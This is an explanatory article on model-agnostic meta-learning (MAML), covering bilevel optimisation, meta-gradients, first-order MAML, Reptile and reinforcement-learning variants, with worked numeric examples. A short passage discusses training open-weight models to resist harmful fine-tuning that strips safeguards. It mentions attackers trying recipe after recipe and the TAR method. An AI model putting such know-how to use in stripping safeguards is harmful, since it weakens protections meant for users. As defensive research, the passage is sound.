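# Model-agnostic meta-learning and its use in training models to withstand distribution shift and fine-tuning

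## What is meta-learning, and what problem does it address?

Meta-learning tries to improve how a model learns, whereas ordinary training only improves what the model does on one problem. A meta-learning run works through many small learning problems, measures how well the model does after learning each one, and then adjusts something the learning depended on, such as the model's starting parameters or the rule for updating them. If this works, the model needs less data to learn an unfamiliar problem. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed MAML, one of the best-known meta-learning methods, which trains the starting parameters.

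Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, that one older definition of meta-learning covers any learner that gets better at a family of tasks as it meets more of them, which includes many methods that nobody would now call meta-learning. They reserve the term for methods that define an explicit objective for the learning process and optimise it directly, as MAML does.

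### Why five examples are too few

A neural network is a function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, for which the usual symbol is $\theta$. The loss, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of examples. Training looks for parameters that make the loss small, nearly always by gradient descent. One computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

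$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step. A full training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

Practitioners usually pre-train a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it, which means continuing gradient descent from the pre-trained parameters on a smaller dataset for the task of interest. Fine-tuning tends to work well with thousands of examples but often fails with five, because the network overfits. A network with thousands or millions of parameters can fit five examples in countless ways, most of them useless on a sixth. Once the network gets all five right, the loss is close to zero and the gradient has almost vanished, so the examples provide no basis for choosing a good fit over a bad one.

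Finn and colleagues show that pre-training a network on many problems of one kind can fail to prepare it to learn a new problem of the same kind. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, to predict the height of a sine wave from the horizontal position. Each wave had its own amplitude and phase. After pre-training on many waves, they fine-tuned the network on five points from a new one, and it overfitted badly. They attribute this to the waves contradicting one another during pre-training. At the same position one wave is high and another is low, so the network doesn't learn a representation that it can easily adapt to a particular wave.

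The same happens with photographs. In a comparison that Finn and colleagues reproduce, a model had to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing one labelled photograph of each, so guessing would score 20%. Fine-tuning scored 28.9%, while matching each new photograph to the most similar labelled one scored 41.1%. With five labelled photographs per class, the two methods scored almost the same, at 49.8% and 51.0% respectively.

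Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) report in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that fine-tuning on very few examples gives "massive overfitting" but can still help a heavily regularised network, meaning one whose training discourages extreme fits. On handwritten characters, it raised their baseline's accuracy from 80.0% to 82.3%, so I would not say that fine-tuning on so few examples always fails.

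### One new character, one example

People who see one letter from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognize it in someone else's handwriting. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews the evidence. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Participants saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. They erred 4.5% of the time, though people's true error rate may well be lower, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A simple image network trained to name 964 characters from 30 other alphabets erred 13.5% of the time when the experimenters reused its features for matching.

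This is called a 20-way, 1-shot problem. In an N-way, K-shot problem, the model gets K labelled examples of each of N classes that it never trained on, NK examples in all, and must then sort new examples into those classes. Random guessing is right one time in N on average.

Each such problem is called a task and consists of a dataset and a loss. We can make a task by picking five characters at random from the collection. One drawing of each character forms the support set, the examples the model adapts on. Other people's drawings of the same five characters form the query set, used to score the adapted model. The two sets must be separate because a model could do perfectly on the support set by memorising it. Picking another five characters gives another task, and the task distribution, $p(\mathcal{T})$, determines which tasks can come up and how often. Vinyals and colleagues argued that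 training conditions should match test conditions. A model that must learn from one example should therefore train on many one-example tasks, none of which include the characters for the final test.

Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the model learns one task from its support set, which in MAML takes one or a few gradient steps. In the outer loop, the training procedure scores the adapted model on the query set and uses the score to update the inner loop's starting point. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (2024) likewise pairs the inner loop with the support set and the outer loop with the query set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as running over the examples of one task and the outer loop as running over the whole set of tasks.

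Written as mathematics, this is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it, which is what "bilevel optimisation" means. In the form that Hospedales and colleagues give, with slightly simpler notation:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_i\big(\theta_i^*(\omega)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_i(\theta;\omega)$$

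Here $i$ runs over the training tasks, $\theta_i^*$ is the model that results from learning task $i$, and $\omega$ is whatever the outer loop controls. In MAML, $\omega$ is the set of starting parameters. The formula idealises MAML a little, because a few gradient steps do not reach the minimum of the support loss. The inner problem is solved with $\omega$ held fixed, and the outer problem chooses $\omega$ by taking into account how the inner solution depends on it. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) gives a simple linear example, in which the prediction for input $x$ on task $j$ is $\langle w_j+\lambda,\, x\rangle$. The inner loop fits $w_j$, a task-specific correction, and the outer loop fits $\lambda$, a common model around which the task models lie.

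Pre-training minimises the model's current loss and has no outer problem to account for later fine-tuning. The bilevel objective instead measures the loss only after the model has adapted.

Meta-learning needs many training tasks. Lake and colleagues retrained prototypical networks, a strong meta-learning method that compares examples, on the original 20-way problem. The error was 13.7% with 30 background alphabets and about 30% with five, though most people know only one or a few alphabets. Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for the general failure, in which what the outer loop learned suits the training tasks but does not carry over to new ones. Results also depend on the details of the task. MAML's 4.2% error on Omniglot looks close to the human error of 4.5%, but the two are not comparable because MAML was tested on an easier version, with characters from different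 alphabets and a much larger set of training characters, many of them rotated copies.

### Before MAML, and what "model-agnostic" claims

The idea is about thirty years older than MAML. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded that the computers of the day were too weak to show much. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1990), Yoshua Bengio and others made the rule for changing a connection between neurons a function with its own parameters, and searched for good parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) applied learned update rules to modern networks in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, using a recurrent network (one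 that carries a memory from step to step) to compute the update from the gradient. Other methods learn a new task without an update rule. Santoro and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained a network with an external memory to make predictions after taking in only a few examples, so it learns a new task by reading the task's dataset. Matching networks, introduced by Vinyals and colleagues, convert images into points in a learned space and label a new image according to the nearest support images.

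MAML learns only a model's starting parameters and uses plain gradient descent to learn each new task. Finn and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" because they claim it applies to any model that learns by gradient descent, provided the loss is smooth enough in the parameters. They also claim that it adds no parameters to the model. A learned update rule needs a second network to produce the updates, and matching networks are hard to adapt to problems other than classification. MAML needs neither a second network nor a special architecture, and Finn and colleagues tested it on regression, image classification and simulated robots. Although the procedure is general, a starting point found for one network can't be used in a network of a different shape. Training also still takes substantial compute, because the outer loop has to solve for every parameter in the model.

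### New tasks, new domains, new attacks

The discussion so far applies to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, but new tasks often come from a different one. Distribution shift is any difference between the data, tasks or attacks a model encounters in training and those it encounters later. It takes three forms, which need to be treated separately.

A model may face new tasks of a kind that its task distribution did not include, which is a distribution shift. A new character from the same collection is an unfamiliar task but not a shift, because it comes from the same distribution. Vinyals and colleagues say that their model will stop working as new tasks diverge far from the training tasks. To test this, they removed all 118 dog classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, trained on the rest, and then tested on five-way, one-shot problems using only dogs.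 Matching on the features of a standard image classifier scored 59.8%, compared with 87.6% when the 118 removed classes were chosen at random. Some of that drop occurs because dogs look alike, which makes them harder to tell apart even without a shift.

It is also hard to know in advance which changes are large. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an update rule on a small network with 20 hidden units. The rule still outperformed standard hand-designed rules when they doubled the number of units or added a second layer, but it failed when they changed the function that computes each unit's output from a sigmoid to ReLU, another common choice.

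When the domain changes, the task stays the same but the inputs differ. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and chairs might have to recognise sketches of them. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish domain adaptation, where some data from the new domain is available, often without labels, from domain generalisation, where the model must cope without further training. Meta-learning's two-level structure suits both, because one can simulate the shift by running the inner loop on some domains and evaluating the result on others.

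Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, including someone who wants to strip out its safeguards or teach it something harmful. A defender can simulate such attacks during training, but the real attacker may use other data, a different learning rate or far more steps. This shift between simulated and real attacks is harder to handle than the other two kinds because an attacker can try one recipe after another and keep the one that works, whereas sketches are not chosen to defeat a classifier. Good average performance against simulated attacks is therefore weak evidence that the model will withstand a real one. Earlier writing on meta-learning uses "adversarial attack" for attacks that don't involve retraining the model. The defence that Hospedales and colleagues list against these uses adversarial validation data in the outer loop.

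The outer loop's objective determines what the model is trained to do. In MAML as originally presented, the objective is a low query loss after a few steps on a new task, which produces a model that adapts quickly. Scoring the adapted model on a domain not used in the inner loop instead favours parameters that cope with distribution shift. To make a model resist adaptation, the inner loop simulates harmful fine-tuning, and the outer loop adjusts the starting parameters so that this fine-tuning achieves little while the model stays useful for ordinary work.

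## How does MAML train a model to learn from a few examples?

During training, MAML simulates the fine-tuning that a user will do later. It adapts a separate copy of the starting parameters to each of several training tasks, then shifts the starting parameters in the direction that would have improved the adapted copies.

The sine waves that Finn and colleagues used are a good running example. Each task is one wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and $\pi$. The positions lie between −5 and 5.

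### One round of training

Training begins with random parameters $\theta$. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution. For the sine waves, this means picking several amplitudes and phases at random.
2. For each task $i$, draw a support set, such as ten points on the wave, and compute the gradient of the loss on it at $\theta$.
3. Take a gradient step from $\theta$ to get parameters adapted to that task: $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_i(\theta)$.
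4. Draw a query set from the same task, meaning new points on the same wave, and compute the loss of the adapted parameters on it.
5. Add up the query losses and take a gradient step on the starting parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_i(\theta'_i)$.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop. Its learning rate is $\alpha$, which Finn and colleagues set to 0.01 for the sine waves. The outer loop has its own learning rate, $\beta$. Every task in the batch starts from the same $\theta$, and the adapted parameters serve only to compute the outer update. The next round starts from the new $\theta$ with a new batch of tasks.

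Written as a single objective, the procedure looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_i(\theta)\big)$$

This sum does not include the loss of $\theta$ itself, so a starting point can do badly on every task and still be the best one, provided that a gradient step on each task gives parameters with low loss on that task.

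After training, the user runs only the inner loop. To adapt the model to a new wave from ten points, the user takes a gradient step on those points, starting from $\theta$, and needs neither a query set nor the other tasks. The user can also take more steps than were used in the inner loop during training. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave network to perform well after one step and found that it kept improving with further steps.

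### Why the query set must be separate

If the outer loop scored each adapted model on its support set, it would reward memorising. For example, suppose each task is to predict an unknown number from one noisy measurement $y$. The model is also a single number, $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-y)^2$, so an inner step moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $y$. Suppose also that the outer loop chooses both $\alpha$ and $\theta$, an option Finn and colleagues mention. If it scores the adapted model on the same measurement, it will choose $\alpha = 1$, because the model then copies $y$, noise included, and its loss is zero.

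Suppose the model is now scored on a second measurement of the same number. Suppose also that the numbers vary between tasks with variance 1, that $\theta$ is at their mean, and that the noise has variance 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the expected loss is 1, the same as with $\alpha = 0$, which ignores the first measurement. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.75, when $\alpha = 0.5$. The outer loop can learn how large a step to take from one example only if it has other examples to test the result on.

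### The meta-gradient

The outer update uses the gradient of the query loss with respect to $\theta$, but this loss depends on $\theta$ only through the adapted parameters $\theta'$. We can find this meta-gradient for one task by shifting $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$ and following the effect through the inner step.

The shift changes the support gradient by approximately $H\delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at $\theta$. Its entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the rate at which the $p$-th component of the gradient changes as the $q$-th parameter changes. The adapted parameters therefore move by $\delta - \alpha H\delta$, or $(I-\alpha H)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Because $H$ is symmetric, the chain rule gives

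$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(\theta') = (I-\alpha H)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(\theta')$$

The left side is the derivative of the query loss with respect to the starting parameters $\theta$. The gradient on the right is the derivative with respect to the adapted parameters $\theta'$, so it measures how the query loss would change if $\theta'$ were altered directly. Training can alter $\theta'$ only through $\theta$, and the factor $(I-\alpha H)$ converts a change in $\theta$ into the resulting change in $\theta'$. The $I$ term passes the change on unmodified, and the $-\alpha H$ term accounts for the different inner gradient at the new starting point.

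In a direction where the support loss is bowl-shaped with curvature $a$, the factor is $1-\alpha a$, and an inner step removes a fraction $\alpha a$ of the distance to the bottom. If $\alpha a$ is close to 1, the step lands near the bottom from almost anywhere, so the starting point hardly matters in that direction and the meta-gradient there is close to zero. If $\alpha a$ is close to 0, nearly all of the initial error remains after the step. If the curvature is negative, as at the top of a hill, the factor exceeds 1 and the step moves two nearby starting points further apart.

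For $K$ inner steps, write $\theta^{(0)}=\theta$ for the start and $\theta^{(K)}$ for the final adapted parameters. Ji, Yang and Liang (2020), in *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, give the meta-gradient as a product with one factor per step:

$$(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(\theta^{(K)})$$

Each $H_j$ is the Hessian of the support loss at $\theta^{(j)}$, the parameters after $j$ inner-loop steps. From right to left, the formula takes the query gradient at the end of the inner loop and multiplies it by one factor for each step, from the last step back to the first. The query set appears only in the gradient on the right, while the support set determines all the factors.

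Products of this kind shrink or grow quickly. In a direction where every factor is 0.9, ten steps leave 35% of the starting point's original effect, so the starting point matters less as the inner loop gets longer. If every factor is 1.1, ten steps multiply the effect by 2.6. This helps explain why Ji and colleagues recommend, based on their convergence proof, making $\alpha$ inversely proportional to the number of inner steps. If each factor is at most $1+c/K$ for some constant $c$, the product over all $K$ steps cannot exceed $e^c$, however large $K$ is. They add that a larger $\alpha$ can be safe where the second derivatives are small, as in most classification and regression problems.

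Standard software can multiply $H$ by a vector without writing out $H$ itself, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. This requires an extra backward pass through the network, which the first-order approximation avoids by leaving out the second derivatives.

### Two tasks, two starting points

An example with one parameter and two tasks shows how MAML's starting point differs from that of ordinary pre-training. The flat task has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, with curvature 1 and its minimum at 0. The steep task has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4(\theta-1)^2$, with curvature 4 and its minimum at 1. The inner learning rate is $\alpha = 0.2$. The support and query losses are both assumed to equal these exact losses, so there is no sampling noise.

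Joint training, which is pre-training on all tasks together, minimises the sum of the two losses with no adaptation step. The slope of the sum is $\theta + 4(\theta-1)$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.8$. This is the average of the two minima weighted by curvature, which is four times as large for the steep task.

MAML minimises the sum after one inner step. The step multiplies the distance from a task's minimum by $1-\alpha a$, which is 0.8 for the flat task and 0.2 for the steep one. A task with its minimum at $c$ then has the loss

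$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a(1-\alpha a)^2(\theta-c)^2$$

so its weight in the average is $a(1-\alpha a)^2$. That comes to 0.64 for the flat task and $4\times 0.04 = 0.16$ for the steep one. The weighted average of the minima is $0.16/(0.64+0.16)$, and MAML settles at $\theta = 0.2$.

The meta-gradient is zero at 0.2, which confirms this. An inner step from 0.2 leads to 0.16 on the flat task and 0.84 on the steep task, where the gradients are 0.16 and −0.64. Multiplying these gradients by their factors of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.128 and −0.128, which sum to zero.

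| Starting point | Summed loss before adaptation | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, $\theta = 0.8$ | 0.40 | 0.208 | 0.131 |
| MAML, $\theta = 0.2$ | 1.30 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

Before adaptation, the loss at MAML's starting point is 3.25 times the loss at joint training's, but after one step the ratio is reversed. MAML gives up performance before adaptation to perform better after it, by starting close to the minimum of the flat task, which is slow to learn. It can start far from the steep task's minimum and still have a low loss on that task after one step, because the step covers 80% of the distance to that minimum, compared with only 20% for the flat task.

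The best starting point also depends on how many adaptation steps the training simulates. If the inner loop takes two steps, MAML settles at about 0.015, very close to the flat task's minimum. From there, the summed loss is 0.003 after two steps but 0.078 after one, which is worse than the one-step loss from 0.2. With enough steps, the starting point makes little difference. After ten steps, even joint training's starting point gives a summed loss below 0.004.

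### When the starting points differ

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, derive the same weighting for any number of tasks and parameters, with a matrix in place of each curvature. They show that joint training and MAML reach the same solution if all the tasks have the same curvature, because both methods then weight every task equally. In this setting, MAML can improve on joint training only if the tasks differ in how fast they can be learned, not just in their solutions.

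MAML's starting point also depends on the inner learning rate $\alpha$. In the two-task example, it is nearer the flat task's minimum only if $\alpha$ lies between 1/7 and 1/3. With a very small $\alpha$, the inner step does almost nothing, and the starting point is close to joint training's 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it is exactly 0.8 again, because the inner step overshoots the steep task's minimum and leaves the parameter 60% as far from each task's minimum as it was before the step.

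Small support sets complicate the result further. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, study linear regression with random inputs, where the model estimates its inner gradient from $m$ examples. They call a task hard if gradient descent is slow on it, so the flat task is the hard one. When a task has the same curvature $a$ in all $d$ dimensions, its weight becomes

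$$a(1-\alpha a)^2 + \frac{d+1}{m}\,\alpha^2a^3$$

The extra term comes from errors in the estimated gradient, which grow with the distance from the minimum and are largest on steep tasks. In the two-task example with five examples per task, the formula gives weights of 0.656 and 1.184, so MAML starts at 0.64, nearer the steep task. The starting point is nearer the flat task only when each task has at least eleven examples. The lesson about slow tasks therefore assumes a fairly accurate inner gradient, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to learn from five examples. Collins and colleagues require $m$ to be much larger than $d$, though they point out that real problems may have far fewer effective dimensions than parameters.

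When that condition holds, they can also say how large MAML's advantage is. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and measure the loss after adaptation above the best achievable on each task. The ratio of joint training's excess loss to MAML's is then approximately

$$1+\frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

where $R$ is the distance between the centre of the easy tasks' solutions and that of the hard tasks' solutions, scaled for the number of dimensions, and $r_H$ is the variance of the hard tasks' solutions around their own centre. If $R^2/r_H$ is 10, joint training has eleven times the excess loss. If the hard tasks' solutions are widely scattered, no single starting point is close to most of them and MAML has little advantage.

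Collins and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a neural network that classified small photographs. Easy tasks had two classes with ten examples each, and hard tasks had twenty classes with one example each. When 99% of the training tasks were hard, MAML scored 21.7% on new hard tasks and joint training scored 9.5%. When only 1% were hard, the scores were 11.8% and 8.2%. MAML's advantage on hard tasks therefore depends on whether the designer of the task distribution includes enough of them.

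Any shared starting point is also a compromise. MAML would learn a starting point of 0 if trained only on the flat task, and 1 if trained only on the steep task. At 0.2, the two tasks' meta-gradients point in opposite directions. Baik, Hong and Lee (2019), in *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning*, measured this conflict in an image classifier as the average angle between each task's meta-gradient and their sum. They found more conflict in the deeper layers, which tend to hold more task-specific features. To reduce it, they scale down each layer's starting parameters before the inner loop begins, using a small second network to compute the amount from the task's support gradient. They report faster adaptation and better accuracy, but the second network adds parameters to plain MAML.

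### What changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of labelled examples. The model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each action the agent could take in its current state. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The loss is the negative of the expected total reward.

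Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simple problem in which a point has to move to a goal inside a square. Each task has a different goal. The policy receives the point's position but not the goal's, so it can learn where the goal is only from the reward, which increases as the point gets closer.

In reinforcement learning, the two loops stay the same, but the data has to come from the policy. For each task, the agent follows the starting policy to collect a support set of trajectories, 20 in the navigation experiment. MAML can't differentiate the expected reward directly because the environment's behaviour is unknown, so it estimates the gradient with a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions associated with high rewards. After the inner step, the agent follows the adapted policy to collect new trajectories, which serve as the query set for the outer update.

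If the inner loop has several steps, the agent has to collect new trajectories after each one, because every step changes the policy and the ordinary policy-gradient estimate is valid only for trajectories from the current policy. A classifier, by contrast, can reuse the same five photographs for all its inner steps. With 20 trajectories per step, an agent that takes three inner steps needs 60 trajectories to adapt to one task and more to evaluate the adapted policy.

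The starting parameters now also determine what data the agent adapts on. A policy that explores the whole square produces better evidence about the goal than one that stays in a corner. *MAME* (2019) therefore splits the meta-gradient into two terms. The first improves the adapted policy for the trajectories it was given, and the second makes the starting policy more likely to produce trajectories that lead to good adaptation. According to *MAME*, MAML does not train the policy to gather useful experience, and a later method, ProMP, adds the missing second term, though estimates of this term can have high variance.

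MAML does not optimise performance before adaptation, which also has more serious consequences in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that MAML's objective typically counts only the rewards of the final adapted policy, so rewards during earlier exploration don't matter. That is fine in a simulator, but the survey gives the example of a robot cook learning its way around a customer's kitchen, where random behaviour early on could be dangerous. It notes that for some applications the objective has to count rewards from the start.

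*Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020) compared MAML with joint training on eight sets of simulated robot tasks. Both methods used the same number of simulator steps in training and up to five policy updates on each new task. Joint training matched or beat MAML on most of the sets. MAML did better on two, a running robot with varying target speeds and a mixed set of manipulation tasks, but only with more simulator steps in training and at least one update on the new task.

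Gao and Sener attribute this to optimisation. MAML's objective is closer to what one wants, but it is harder to minimise, and MAML typically uses half its samples on the inner loop. Under the theoretical guarantees they cite, MAML needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$ to reduce the gradient of its objective to size $\epsilon$, while joint training needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 64 times as many samples for MAML and 16 times as many for joint training. These are worst-case figures, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

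*From Trajectories to Instructions* (Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi, 2026) introduces LA-MAML, a variant that uses no trajectories in the inner loop. It adapts the policy in a single step, using a learned encoding of a written instruction for the task. Singla et al. report that this is an effective and efficient substitute. However, someone must be able to describe the task in words, whereas MAML's gradient step needs only the rewards.

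## How is the two-level problem solved when the model is large?

Software must differentiate through the whole inner run to compute the exact meta-gradient, so it has to keep a record of every inner step. This is practical for a small image classifier trained for five inner steps, but it soon becomes impractical as the model grows or the run gets longer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to approximate the meta-gradient, or to compute it without the full record.

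### What the exact meta-gradient costs

The backward pass works through the factors $I-\alpha H_j$ from the last inner step to the first. Each factor depends on the parameters at that step and on the activations, the intermediate outputs of the network's layers. All of this has to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches it. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, give the peak memory for $K$ inner steps as

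$$O\big(K\,(|A|+|\theta|+|v|)\big)$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the activations for one step, $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters and $|v|$ is the size of the optimiser's own state, such as its momentum. Take a network with a billion parameters at four bytes each, trained with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two further numbers per parameter. Each inner step adds 12 GB before any activations, so a hundred steps add 1.2 terabytes.

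Even small networks can run out of memory. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) found that MAML with a four-layer image network filled the memory of a 12 GB graphics processor at about 16 inner steps. Training time also grows with the number of inner steps. In *How to train your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) measured 294 milliseconds per training iteration with one inner step and 1,028 with five, or roughly 180 more for each added step.

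Storing only some of the steps and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes longer. Forward-mode differentiation computes the derivatives as the run proceeds, without storing the steps, but it takes one pass per starting parameter, and MAML has one starting parameter for every parameter in the network.

### Treating the inner run as a fixed displacement

First-order MAML is the simplest way out. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, describe it by writing the inner run as a sum of steps, so that the adapted parameters are $\theta'=\theta+\Delta$. In truth $\Delta$ changes when $\theta$ changes, because the inner gradients come out differently. First-order MAML treats $\Delta$ as a constant, which turns every factor $I-\alpha H_j$ into $I$. The outer update becomes

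$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \sum_i \nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_i(\theta'_i)$$

In practice, one copies the starting parameters $\theta$, runs the inner loop on the copy to get adapted parameters $\theta'$, computes an ordinary query gradient at $\theta'$ and applies it to $\theta$. Only the final $\theta'$ needs to be kept from the inner loop, so memory does not grow with the number of steps. The method still differs from joint training, which computes its gradient at $\theta$ instead of $\theta'$.

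The straight-through estimator gives the same update. In general, it passes a gradient backwards through an operation as if the operation had returned its input unchanged. Programmers often use it for steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. Here the operation is the entire inner run, which can therefore use any optimiser, including one that software can't differentiate. TAR, a method for making language models resist harmful fine-tuning, uses the estimator in this way.

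In the two-task example, first-order MAML replaces the factors of 0.8 and 0.2 with 1, so the two tasks' gradients no longer cancel at exact MAML's solution, $\theta=0.2$. The query gradients sum to −0.48 there, so the updates increase $\theta$ to 0.5, where the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4. The steep task has too much influence because the approximation doesn't account for how much of that task's error the inner step will remove.

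### Reptile: moving the start towards the adapted parameters

Nichol and colleagues also introduced Reptile, which does without a query gradient. It draws a task, takes $k$ ordinary training steps on it to get $\tilde\theta$, and moves the starting parameters part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$$

With $k=1$ the displacement is a single gradient step, so Reptile is the same as joint training. With more steps it becomes a different method. On the sine waves, Reptile's starting point outputs roughly zero everywhere, which is also the best joint training can do. But after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, the model fits that wave closely.

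In the two-task example, two inner steps cover 36% of the distance to the flat task's minimum and 96% of the distance to the steep task's. The two displacements balance at $\theta = 0.96/(0.36+0.96)$, or about 0.73. Each method in the table below settles at a weighted average of the two minima, and the methods differ only in the weight they give a task of curvature $a$.

| Method | Weight of a task | Flat task | Steep task | Starting point | Summed loss after one step |
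|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | $a$ | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.208 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | $a(1-\alpha a/2)$ | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.175 |
| First-order MAML, one inner step | $a(1-\alpha a)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Exact MAML, one inner step | $a(1-\alpha a)^2$ | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.064 |

Longer inner runs bring Reptile closer to 0.5 but never past it, because each displacement approaches the full distance to its task's minimum, and the displacements then balance at the midpoint. This fits an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile moves toward a point close to every task's set of solutions.

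They have a firmer explanation for why all three methods work, based on a Taylor expansion for small $\alpha$. Suppose that the inner run uses two batches of examples from one task. Let $G$ be the average gradient that joint training would use, and let $C$ be the direction in which the inner product of the two batches' gradients increases. When that inner product is positive, a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, so moving along $C$ makes learning from a few examples carry over to the rest of the task. The average gradients are approximately

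$$\text{MAML: } G-2\alpha C \qquad \text{first-order MAML: } G-\alpha C \qquad \text{Reptile: } 2G-\alpha C$$

Relative to $G$, MAML puts twice as much weight on $C$ as first-order MAML does and four times as much as Reptile does. First-order MAML keeps half of that weight without computing second derivatives, because the query gradient at $\theta'$ reflects how the loss curves between $\theta$ and $\theta'$.

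First-order MAML does need separate query data, though. When Nichol and colleagues let its final batch overlap with the batches from earlier inner steps, accuracy fell, and no choice of step size restored it. Reptile was not sensitive to the overlap.

### Why the approximation can cost so little

Finn and colleagues compared first-order and exact MAML on MiniImagenet, a set of 100 classes of small photographs. With one labelled photograph for each of five classes, first-order MAML scored 48.07% and exact MAML 48.70%. With five per class, the scores were 63.15% and 63.11%. Leaving out the extra backward pass sped up network computation by roughly 33%. (Antoniou and colleagues credit the approximation with a factor of three, which does not match the original figure.)

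This seems to conflict with the example, where the starting point moves from 0.2 to 0.5 because the two tasks' curvatures differ by a factor of four. If the curvatures were equal, Reptile and first-order MAML would settle at the same point as joint training and exact MAML. MiniImagenet tasks may well be more alike in curvature than the flat and steep tasks, since they all have five classes and the same number of examples, drawn from one pool. This is a guess, because Finn and colleagues did not measure curvature.

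"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" partly attributes the first-order approximation's good performance to ReLU networks being locally almost linear, which suggests that the second derivatives may be close to zero. This can't be the full explanation, because a linear model with squared loss still has a curved loss, as the two-task example shows.

*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) analyzes how small training can make the gradient of MAML's objective, assuming one inner step and smooth losses that need not be convex. Exact MAML can bring the gradient below any $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, provided that each iteration uses on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples. First-order MAML gets stuck at a level proportional to $\alpha\sigma$, where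 $\sigma$ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ. In the two-task example, exact MAML's summed objective has a slope of 0.24 at 0.5, and further first-order training will not reduce it.

First-order MAML's floor is low if the inner learning rate is small or the tasks are similar. Exact MAML also has a floor in few-shot learning, because the inner gradient comes from only $m$ examples. This floor is proportional to $\tilde\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the noise in the gradient from a single example. With one or five photographs per class, the noise may easily hide the error from the missing second derivatives. In a small matrix-factorisation problem with noisy gradients, Fallah and colleagues found that the methods did about equally well when the tasks were similar, but first-order MAML fell behind when they were less similar.

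The MiniImagenet comparison was also too imprecise to detect a small drop in accuracy, because the one-shot scores had error margins of about 1.8 percentage points. How the test images are classified can change the score by more than that. Reptile scored 49.97% on the same problem when it classified all the test images of a task together, which lets information leak between them, but 47.07% when it classified them one at a time. The published MAML scores come from classifying them together.

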